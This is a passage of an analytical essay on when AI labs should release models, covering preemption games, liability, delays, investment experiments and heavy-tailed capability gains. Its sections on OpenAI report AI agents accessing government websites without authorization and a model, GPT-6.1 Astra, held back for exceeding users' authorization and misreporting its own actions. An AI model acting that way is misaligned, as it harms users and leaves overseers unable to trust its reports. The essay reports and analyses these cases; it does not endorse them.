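This changes two of Tan's policy conclusions. He argues that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces everyone that D is large, would not slow the race, but it could if each player also believed that the other had become more cautious. Tan expects monitoring to help while a rival is far from being able to deploy, because a player can then safely wait. But he warns that it could set off a sprint when a rival is close, and a player who saw the rival preparing to deploy would indeed have reason to go first.

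### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes making the leader pay an extra penalty if its system is unsafe. The penalty doesn't cancel out, because the follower doesn't pay it. A penalty of 2D, or 400 in the example, raises the preemption threshold to the social optimum of 55.6. Tan admits that no company or country could post twice the cost of global ruin as collateral, but a smaller penalty would still raise the threshold part of the way to the optimum.

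The penalty also raises the leader's break-even point to 77.8. Between 55.6 and 77.8, a player who fears preemption would still deploy at an expected loss to itself, although the two players' combined payoff, not counting the penalty, would be positive. Liability therefore prevents deployments that are harmful overall but doesn't stop players from racing at a loss.

The required sum depends on when the player forfeits it. In Tan's equation, the leader pays only if the system is unsafe, and the chance of that is 10 percent. But he also describes collateral that a player would lose for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. A guaranteed loss of 40 is the same expected loss as a 10 percent chance of losing 400. A penalty for skipping certification could therefore be a tenth as large, which makes the proposal more practical than the 2D rule suggests.

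His other remedy is to give the follower a share of the prize, through an agreement such as a windfall clause. The required share is (1−π)D/[I + 2(1−π)D], or 40 percent in the example. This raises both the preemption threshold and the leader's break-even point to 55.6, so neither player would deploy at a loss. With an equal split, a player would never deploy just to avoid coming second.

Prize-sharing works only if the follower trusts the winner to pay. Huisman and colleagues point out that once a leader has invested, it may no longer have a reason to make the payment it promised. The problem is worse in Tan's race, because he assumes the winner gains control over everyone else. If two companies are under the same legal system, a court could enforce the agreement.

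### Would a mandatory delay make models worse?

Qi (2026) asks how regulators should respond to preemption in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, which Qi labels "preliminary and incomplete". In the paper's setup, two labs each develop a model whose quality rises with time, but more and more slowly. Better models cause less harm, and the lab that releases first gets the larger share of the market.

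In Qi's numerical example, the first lab to release gets 70 percent of the market. A lab with no rival would release at time 2.4, when the model has reached 91 percent of its maximum quality. With a rival, preemption brings the first release forward to 0.38, when quality is only 32 percent. The best date for society is 2.64. A tax equal to the harm delays the first release only to 0.78, because it doesn't remove the advantage of being first.

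In Qi's paper, both labs release at 0.38. But under the same payoffs, the second lab would do better to wait until 2.4, as a follower does in Fudenberg and Tirole's theory. Preemption would then cause one premature release rather than two, so the paper probably overstates the harm. Qi also argues that more labs would make the first release even earlier, but Fudenberg and Tirole's warning about more than two firms applies here.

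Qi claims that a mandatory delay makes models worse, assuming that a lab must stop development when it announces a model, then wait a fixed period before releasing it. In Qi's account, labs would announce earlier by the length of the wait, so the public would get a less developed model on the same date as before.

This does not follow from Qi's equations. A fixed wait reduces the leader's and follower's payoffs by the same percentage, so the two payoffs are still equal at the same announcement date. Labs would therefore announce at 0.38 as before and release the same model later.

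Labs would announce earlier only if they could keep improving the model during the wait. A lab facing a delay of 0.2 could then announce at 0.18, keep working and release at 0.38. In Qi's model, a delay shorter than 0.38 therefore leaves the first model's quality unchanged whether or not development stops. A longer delay improves the model if work continues.

The assumption that development stops is partly realistic. A test result covers only the version tested, so a regulator has good reason to require a lab to submit a model that won't change during the review. But the lab could still strengthen the filters and monitoring around that model, or prepare for misuse. Qi also accepts that a delay could be worthwhile if the review screened out bad models. A mandatory wait in which nobody tests or improves anything would only postpone the release.

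A minimum quality standard avoids the problem, because a lab cannot meet it by announcing early. If the standard were set at the quality a model reaches by time 2.64, both labs would release then, since neither would gain by waiting longer. The standard works only if a regulator can measure quality reliably. If a test passed 40 percent of unsafe models and its errors were independent between attempts, a lab that submitted the same unsafe model twice would have a 64 percent chance of passing at least once.

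## Do people, firms and AI labs wait as the theory says?

In laboratory experiments, people tend to invest too early at first and learn to wait with practice, but when a rival can take the whole prize, practice leads them to invest earlier. Copper and oil companies have responded to uncertainty about as much as the theory predicts. AI labs have held back several models for safety reasons, but they publish too little about those decisions for a comparable test.

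### Learning to wait

In *Learning to Wait* (2009), Oprea, Friedman and Anderson turned McDonald and Siegel's problem into a computer game. Their 2007 working paper, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, describes how 69 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, each played 80 rounds for money. At the start of each round, the student saw the cost of an investment, between 50 and 110 points. A line on the screen showed the investment's value, which began at the cost and moved up or down five times a second. A student who clicked a button earned the value at that moment minus the cost.

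At every step, the opportunity also had a small, fixed chance of disappearing, and a student who hadn't clicked by then earned nothing. This chance replaced the discount rate and works the same way as the supersession rate (λ). An opportunity lasted about 29 or 67 seconds on average, depending on the group.

| Group | Size of each move | Average life | Multiple in theory | First 20 rounds | Last 20 rounds |
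|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.55% | 29 seconds | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Medium A | 1.55% | 67 seconds | 1.49 | 1.26 | 1.37 |
| Medium B | 3% | 29 seconds | 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| High | 3% | 67 seconds | 1.80 | 1.48 | 1.80 |

The Low group was close to the theoretical multiple from the start. In their first 20 rounds, the other groups required only 54 to 62 percent of the recommended margin over cost. By the last 20 rounds, the High group's average margin had reached the recommended level, but the Medium groups' margins were still about a fifth to a quarter below it.

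The High group's average is less impressive than it looks because its members' individual multiples diverged. Their standard deviation rose from 0.21 in the first 20 rounds to 0.82 in the last 20. Waiting too long cost these students little on average, so they had little reason to stop doing it.

Students in all groups responded to volatility and to the risk of expiry in the direction the theory predicts, but too weakly. Higher volatility raised their multiples by about 70 percent of the predicted amount, and a higher risk of expiry lowered them by about 65 percent of the predicted amount.

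Students could approach the best threshold by trial and error, without solving the equations. They raised their thresholds after rounds in which hindsight showed they had invested too early, and lowered them after missing a profitable opportunity. When Oprea and colleagues simulated this kind of adjustment over 300 rounds, the thresholds ended close to the best one in every group.

A frontier lab gets far less practice. It makes a few major releases a year and never finds out what would have happened if it had released on another date. It might therefore wait too little, as students did in the early rounds. But with λ at 3 and volatility (σ) at 40 percent, the theoretical multiple for a frontier model is only 1.17, almost the same as in the Low group, where even beginners did well. So even an inexperienced lab may judge fairly well how much demand to wait for. The game had no safety test,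 so it provides no evidence on whether people wait long enough for one.

### Learning to race

The same researchers, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, added rivals in *Preemption Games* (2010). According to their 2008 working paper, 72 students played 10 rounds alone, then 25 rounds in groups of three, then 10 more alone. Each student had an investment cost between 50 and 80 points, which the others couldn't see. In the groups of three, the first to invest earned the investment's value minus their cost, and the other two got nothing.

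A student playing alone with a cost of 60 should wait until the value reaches 90 or 108, depending on how the value tends to grow and how soon the opportunity is likely to expire. Against two rivals, the same student should invest by the time the value reaches about 67. The student can still demand a small margin because the rivals may have higher costs, whereas a firm in a winner-takes-all race with an identical rival cannot.

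The students behaved much as predicted. When they had rivals, half of them had invested by the time the value reached 66 or 67, compared with about 80 or 87 when they were alone. Students whose opportunities tended to last longer waited for higher values when alone, but having longer-lasting opportunities made no detectable difference when they had rivals.

The students became less patient with practice. Their margins in the competitive rounds started at 7 to 8 points and shrank by 0.1 to 0.2 points a round. The most profitable fixed margin against other students' actual choices was 7.5 points, so they were moving earlier than was most profitable.

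The student with the lowest cost won about 80 percent of the time. Anderson and colleagues call this efficient, which is right if the costs are real. But if a lab's release cost is low only because the lab ignores some of the harm its model could do, the same kind of competition would favor the least careful lab.

The experiment could not show whether people would race at a loss, as in Tan's theory of shared catastrophe, because the software stopped students from investing below their own cost. Losers also received nothing, so labs that can still make good profits in second place should feel less pressure than these students did.

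### Copper mines and oil wells

Testing the theory on real companies is harder, because researchers can see when a firm invested but not the threshold it had in mind. Harchaoui and Lasserre (1995), in *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, therefore calculated the threshold the theory implies for 60 major investments by 38 Canadian copper firms, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. For each investment date, they used past copper prices and interest rates to calculate how far above a mine's average cost the copper price should have been before the firm went ahead. The required markup averaged between about 43 and 100 percent, depending on how they valued the option.

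They then compared these markups with the prices at which firms invested. Under option theory, those prices should rise in proportion to the markup factor, whereas under the break-even rule the markup should not affect them.

The results contradicted the break-even rule in all three versions of their model. In two versions, the size of the response was also statistically consistent with option theory. The third, which values a mine by comparing it with traded assets, failed that test, but one of its simplifying assumptions failed too, so they considered the result inconclusive. In the paper they published in 2001, they use the traded-asset method and conclude that the theory explains the size and timing of the investments satisfactorily. They also report that the results don't depend crucially on geometric Brownian motion (GBM), since simulations with a mean-reverting price, which tends to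 return to a normal level, led to similar conclusions. Those simulations don't cover prices that jump.

Raising volatility (σ) by a tenth, from 14 to about 15.4 percent, raised the price at which a firm would invest by only about 2 percent. The sample also includes only investments that went ahead. The researchers assumed that each firm had held its option for up to six years before investing, but they had no data on deposits that firms never developed, where they may have waited too long.

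Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, studied oil drilling in Texas. He measured uncertainty as the oil price volatility that traders expected, which he inferred from the prices of options on oil futures. When expected volatility changed, companies adjusted their drilling by about as much as was optimal in his model. He calculated that a company ignoring such changes would lose a significant amount of money. Expected volatility explained drilling better than volatility calculated from past prices, which suggests that companies were looking ahead.

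Uncertainty can hasten investment rather than delay it when projects take years to build, as Marmer and Slade (2018) explain in *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, a study of American copper mines. An owner who waits for high prices before starting construction may not have a mine ready in time to profit from them. A lab can release a finished model within days, so this exception matters more when deciding whether to start training than when deciding whether to release.

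Copper and oil companies have decades of public prices from which to estimate volatility, and an undeveloped deposit doesn't become worthless within four months. Their behavior is good evidence that firms can wait sensibly for better market conditions. But that kind of waiting is worth little for a frontier model. Neither study tests the more important prediction, that a firm will wait for a scheduled test result if the result could change its decision.

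### A delay for information: OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI's three-week delay of its open-weight model in summer 2025 is the AI case that best fits waiting for information. OpenAI could not have reversed the release, and its testers needed only weeks to answer their questions.

Three weeks is within the 36-day limit calculated earlier for a perfect test with λ at 3, but longer than the 16-day limit for a test that passes 40 percent of unsafe models and fails 5 percent of safe ones. Those limits were based on invented payoffs, and a developer that can never withdraw a dangerous model probably has more to lose than the lab in the example.

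The delay had option value only if OpenAI would have kept the weights private after a bad result. The results were reassuring, so outsiders never saw what the company would have done after a bad one.

### A promise that depends on rivals: Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, the company would instead delay development if it judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant and believed it had a significant lead over its rivals. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

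This fits the theory of preemption, in which waiting is worth less when a rival is likely to go ahead. A lab would gain little from an unconditional promise to stop if it expects its rivals to continue regardless.

But the promise could have influenced what rivals did. A lone decision-maker never benefits from giving up the freedom to choose later, but a lab in a race may, because a rival that believes its promise can wait more safely. When Anthropic made its promise conditional, it gained flexibility but gave up some of this reassurance. How much it gave up depends on whether rivals had believed the original promise or planned around it, and there is no public evidence on that.

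The change is also a statement about future decisions, so it does not show that Anthropic launched any particular model sooner because of a rival. In April 2026, two months after the change, the company kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public to give defenders a head start.

### A pause for repairs: OpenAI's training in September 2026

In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing cases in which its AI agents exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. The company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

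OpenAI already knew about the problem and was waiting for it to be fixed. The condition for resuming was better protection, not the result of a particular test. That condition included no date or standard that outsiders could check, so they could not judge whether the pause was too short or too long.

Unlike a lab that holds back a finished model, a lab that pauses training avoids spending more on computing until it has better safeguards, but it also postpones learning what the finished model can do. As with Pindyck's projects of uncertain difficulty, the developer can get some of that information only by continuing to train.

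### A failed test: GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, a week after the training pause, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had planned to launch the model in October. OpenAI expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in completing tasks without human help.

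Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what users had authorized, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two faults are worse together, because a user who relies on the model's report may not discover that it exceeded its authority. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, also describes the new model as more prone to deception than earlier ones.

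Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behavior.

By then OpenAI had the results, so it was no longer waiting for information. Even so, the case is the best public evidence that a safety evaluation can stop a lab from releasing a commercially promising model.

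News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI would still release the model. Associated Press called the decision a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI would not release it. A delay suggests repairs, whereas a cancellation means that OpenAI had given up its option to release this model.

Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. He called for evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests.

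OpenAI also had less to lose by waiting than a lab with nothing new to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models the week before. The gain from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra was therefore only the income it would add to what those models already earned.

This can change the decision considerably. In the earlier example, a safe release gained the lab $100 million and an unsafe one lost it $500 million, so releasing without testing was worthwhile on average if the lab was more than 83 percent sure the model was safe. If an existing product already earned most of that income and the new model added only $20 million, the lab would have to be more than 96 percent sure. OpenAI's caution with an upgrade is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a model it needed to catch up with a rival.

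Politics may also have influenced the decision. Sam Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Holding back a model then could have improved OpenAI's standing with the government, which would make a delay more attractive even if the safety case were unchanged.

### What outsiders cannot see

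The length of a delay does not show whether it was sensible. With the payoffs in the earlier example and a perfect test, a five-week wait would be just within the limit for a lab with λ at 3 and well within it for one with λ at 1. But if the second lab were 99 percent sure its model was safe, it should wait no more than 17 days. Outsiders don't know any lab's estimates of these quantities. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the published information about GPT-6.1 Astra did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

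Motives are equally hard to separate. *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment*, a study of companies that drill additional wells near existing ones, explains that firms in most industries probably have reasons to wait and learn from one another. Researchers can rarely distinguish this motive from other strategic ones, such as the advantage of moving first. The study used these wells because one company's drilling affects the value of its neighbors' options almost entirely through the information it reveals. AI releases don't meet this condition, since a rival's launch both reveals information and takes customers. A lab may also delay because it lacks computing capacity or its product is unfinished, and describe the delay as a safety measure.

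Delays that labs never announce can also make labs look less patient than they are, and missing data had a similar effect in the waiting experiment. Students in the High group invested in 548 of their 1,440 rounds, because most opportunities expired first. The average multiple in those 548 rounds was 1.36. It rose to 1.61 after Oprea and colleagues corrected for the expired rounds, which were more common among patient students.

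They could make that correction because they had a record of every opportunity. Nobody outside the labs knows how many finished models a developer has held back until a newer one replaced them, so anyone who studied only released models would underestimate how long labs are willing to wait. Relying on announced delays would probably lead to an overestimate, since a lab has more reason to publicize a decision that makes it look careful than one to cut an evaluation short.

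## Are capability gains and their payoffs heavier-tailed than the lognormal?

AI capability has sometimes jumped and sometimes started growing faster, but the records are too short to show whether the gains follow a power law. Returns to patents and startups are extremely skewed, and patent returns seem to have a heavier upper tail than a lognormal.

### What would count as heavier

The lognormal is already heavy-tailed, because its probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. The standard model therefore allows for some very large gains. It fails only if log gains (changes in the logarithm of a quantity) are extreme more often than a normal distribution allows.

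Under a power law with tail index ζ, the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−ζ). If ζ is 2, each doubling of x divides the chance by four. Under a lognormal, each doubling divides the chance by a larger factor than the one before.

The table compares three invented distributions, each with a 10 percent chance that a new release at least doubles some measure of capability. The lognormal has a median of no change.

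| Gain of at least | Lognormal | Power law, index 2 | Power law, index 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 5 times | 1 in 680 | 1 in 63 | 1 in 25 |
| 10 times | 1 in 97,000 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 50 |
| 100 times | 1 in 120 million billion | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 500 |

The result also depends on the unit of measurement. Doubling has a clear meaning for money and time because they have a natural zero. A test index usually doesn't, and stretching the top of its scale would give the gains a fatter tail even if the models stayed the same.

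### A new trend, a jump or a power law

Geometric Brownian motion (GBM) assumes a constant average growth rate, constant volatility and no jumps. A lasting change in trend breaks the first assumption. The surprises around the new trend may still be normally distributed, so a lab could keep the formula and recalculate the threshold with the new growth rate.

Occasional jumps make the value's path discontinuous. The value might rise by half overnight, for example, and then continue as before. If jumps have a typical size, the lab can still estimate their average effect.

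Gains that follow a power law have no typical size. The largest gain so far is a poor predictor of how large the next record will be, and if the tail index is 1 or less, the average gain is infinite.

Suppose the logarithm of some measure rises by 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 and then 0.4. The fourth gain could be a single jump, the start of a faster trend or an ordinary draw from a power law, and five gains are too few to tell which.

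### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times human experts on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR then fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. That is growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year, which looks like a change of trend.

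Some of the speed-up may come from the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the AIs as tasks taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR put GPT-4o at about 6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour, so much of that gain was below 30 minutes, where difficulty rises little.

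Individual horizons are also imprecise. METR estimated 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, but the second estimate's confidence interval ran from 170 to 729. Some of the error affects both models equally, since they attempted the same tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's data are therefore better suited to measuring a trend than to judging whether one model was an outlier.

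Claude Opus 4.6 once looked like such an outlier. An amateur analysis, akimakimov's *AGI Progress Journal*, put its horizon of 870 minutes at 1.95 times the trend, or 1.43 standard deviations above it. A normal distribution produces a surprise that large about 8 percent of the time, so finding one among the 17 record-setting models in METR's original data would be unremarkable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR later corrected a mistake in its method and now estimates the horizon at about 12 hours. That is about one standard deviation above the same trend.

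METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks. If a recent model had made an enormous leap, this test could not show how large it was.

### Faster falls in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to reason or assist users. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, which is a word or part of one (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

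In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the loss of 13 of the company's models on a fixed sample of its code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between four and ten.

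A drop of 0.156 raises the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token by about 17 percent, compared with 2 percent for a drop of 0.022, but a sevenfold faster fall does not mean a sevenfold gain in ability.

The data may also show a jump instead of a new trend. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fall should slow again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI is now speeding up the research itself, the faster fall should continue. The two explanations fit the data from the ten months since February 2026 about equally well.

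The result may be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, although Mowshowitz doubts it. The code sample is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. Anthropic published its own curve on December 4, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Techkoll reports that METR also saw a faster fall in that curve, though a less clear one. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

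Loss also doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practice solving problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability still rises at 52 percent of the open-weight frontier's rate.

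The reverse happened in 2026, when loss began to fall much faster but neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's showed a matching break in trend. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra output, an ability that can raise test scores even when loss hardly changes. A fat tail in one measure is therefore poor evidence of a fat tail in another.

### Capability indices

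In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures. Progress had sped up on three of them: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizon and a collection of math tests. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and earlier ones, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

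Industry-wide results can mislead because the leading lab may differ before and after a break. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at the labs separately and found that OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, each only once and by a factor of about two. On that account, the two companies made the same change in method at different times. Anthropic's speed-up let it catch up with OpenAI and take the lead, but the leading models are not improving four times as fast as they were before either break.

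METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's broader estimate was that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought AI itself probably caused most of the increase but had no decisive evidence.

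METR considered a jump alone and rejected it. But *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that the published points also fit a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The choice of tests also affects the result. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's differ because Anthropic's includes more coding and agent tasks, while math has more influence on Epoch AI's at the top end.

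### How steady progress produces sudden scores

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard math problems. The best model scored about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

A score like this cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent, so it can rise quickly in the middle even when ability improves at a constant rate. Epoch AI uses a logistic formula to convert ability into the chance of solving a question:

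P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If every question had the same a and b, and ability rose steadily for 14 months, the scores would be:

| Months since launch | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 3.5 | 22% |
| 7 | 59% |
| 10.5 | 89% |
| 14 | 97.6% |

The score rises by 17 points in the first quarter of the period and by 67 in the middle half. Real questions vary in difficulty, which would make the rise more gradual, but two widely separated scores are still not evidence of a jump in ability.

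The change was even sharper in the UK AI Security Institute's network tests. In December 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

Long tasks can turn a modest improvement into this kind of result. Suppose an attack requires 100 steps and a single failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time completes 0.6 percent of attacks. With 99 percent success per step, it completes 37 percent, and with 99.9 percent success, it completes 90 percent. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so their completion rates should rise less sharply.

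The change may still matter to a buyer. A buyer who needs a whole job done gets little from a model that usually fails near the end, so the model's value can jump even if its ability at each step rises smoothly.

### Do abilities emerge abruptly?

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which models performed at about chance below a certain size and sharply better above it.

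Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. For example, a model adding large numbers gets no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit, the improvement was smooth. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the apparent jumps involved just two scoring methods.

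The choice of scoring method may not explain all sudden jumps in capability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scoring.

Luck in training also affects whether a model learns a skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. On some tasks the models split into those that learned the skill and those that did not. Larger models were more likely to learn it, so a steady rise in the odds could look like a sudden breakthrough.

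If a lab can afford only one full-size training run, its model might learn a skill that it would have missed on another run. This is a reason to expect jumps between releases, but not a power law, because the runs that learn the skill and the runs that miss it are a fixed distance apart.

### From capability to payoff

Suppose a model's release value V is proportional to its capability raised to the power γ. If capability is lognormal, V is lognormal too, with its volatility multiplied by γ. If capability follows a power law with index ζ, V follows one with index ζ/γ. For example, if ζ is 2, a γ of 2 gives V an index of 1 and an infinite mean, while a γ of one-half gives it an index of 4 and makes extreme payoffs much rarer.

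Competition raises γ. If every customer bought only the best model, a tiny lead would be worth the whole market, but customers also buy models just behind the leader.

The difficulty of real work may lower γ. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons implied by test scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the test-based horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the tests implied, which suggests a γ below 1. The gap alone would not lower γ, since dividing every horizon by 33 leaves the percentage gains unchanged.

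AI companies do not publish revenue for individual models, so nobody outside the labs can estimate γ from sales or estimate a tail index for model revenue.

### Patents and startups

The payoffs from other kinds of innovation are better documented. In *Technology policy for a world of skew-distributed outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) examined eight sets of inventions and innovations. The most valuable tenth of each set earned between 48 and 93 percent of that set's total returns.

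*The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2007) estimated tail indices for patents. The distributions looked roughly lognormal overall, but their upper tails were fatter than a lognormal's. The tail index was about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns, low enough for the mean to be infinite, and about 3 to 5 for citations by later patents. An invention's technical influence, as measured by citations, therefore has a much thinner tail than the money it earns.

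The investment firm Correlation Ventures published returns on 21,640 US venture financings from 2004 to 2013. In the table, the lognormal matches the observed shares at 1 and 50 times the investment, and the power law matches them at 10 and 50 times.

| Return of at least | Observed | Lognormal | Power law, index 1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 35.2% | 35.2% | Does not apply |
| 5 times | 9.9% | 9.4% | 10.8% |
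| 10 times | 4.0% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 times | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 50 times | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The lognormal and the power law both fit well, despite the large sample, but the chance of a thousandfold return is about 1 in 180,000 under the lognormal and 1 in 18,000 under the power law. Fewer than 100 of the financings returned at least 50 times the investment, so the choice between the two curves depends on a small number of exceptional companies.

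These figures describe differences between finished projects, whereas GBM describes how one project's value changes over time. William Reed showed in 2001 that GBM can produce a power law across projects if each one stops at a random time. Some projects run much longer than others, and a few of those grow very large.

The tail index is then the positive root β of an equation like the one for the release threshold:

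½σ²β(β−1) + αβ = λ

With no expected growth and a supersession rate (λ) of 3, model values at supersession would have a tail index of 6.6 at 40 percent volatility (σ) and 3.6 at 80 percent. Skewed revenue across many models would therefore not prove that any one model's value jumps. A lab deciding whether to wait needs to know how its own model's value might change during the wait, which patent and venture data do not measure.

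### How many releases would settle it?

One way to test for fat tails is to compare how well the normal and Laplace distributions fit log gains. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and tails that fall exponentially, so if log gains follow it, gains have a power-law tail.

Each new gain favors one distribution over the other by some ratio, and the logarithms of these ratios add up. If the gains really are Laplace, the average addition per gain is

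(ln π − 1)/2 ≈ 0.072

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, so a researcher would need about 41 gains on average. If the gains are normally distributed, each adds ½ − ln(π/2), or about 0.048, on average, so reaching the same odds in favor of the normal would take about 62 gains.

The available records are much shorter. The last column shows the odds a researcher could typically expect in favor of fat tails if the gains really were Laplace:

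| Record | Gains between successive models | Typical odds |
|---|---|---|
| METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, record-setting models | 10 | 2.1 to 1 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 12 | 2.4 to 1 |
| METR's original time horizons, record-setting models | 16 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Leaders of Epoch AI's index since GPT-4 | 17 | 3.4 to 1 |

These odds are optimistic because they assume that the trend never changes and that the measurements are exact. If measurement error varied as much as the gains, the researcher would need about 470 gains instead of 41. Lists of record-setting models also omit every release that fell short of the record, so they contain no losses and few small gains.

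The lead on Epoch AI's index has changed about once every 49 days. At that rate, 41 gains would take five and a half years and 470 would take 63 years, during which labs would almost certainly change how they train models.

One extreme gain could be more informative about the tail than dozens of ordinary ones. In the first table, a tenfold gain is about 390 times as likely under a power law with an index of 2 as under the lognormal, but even under that power law it happens only once in 250 releases. A researcher who saw such a gain would have to rule out a one-off jump, or an easy stretch in the scale like the one Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

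## Does the waiting rule survive heavy-tailed gains?

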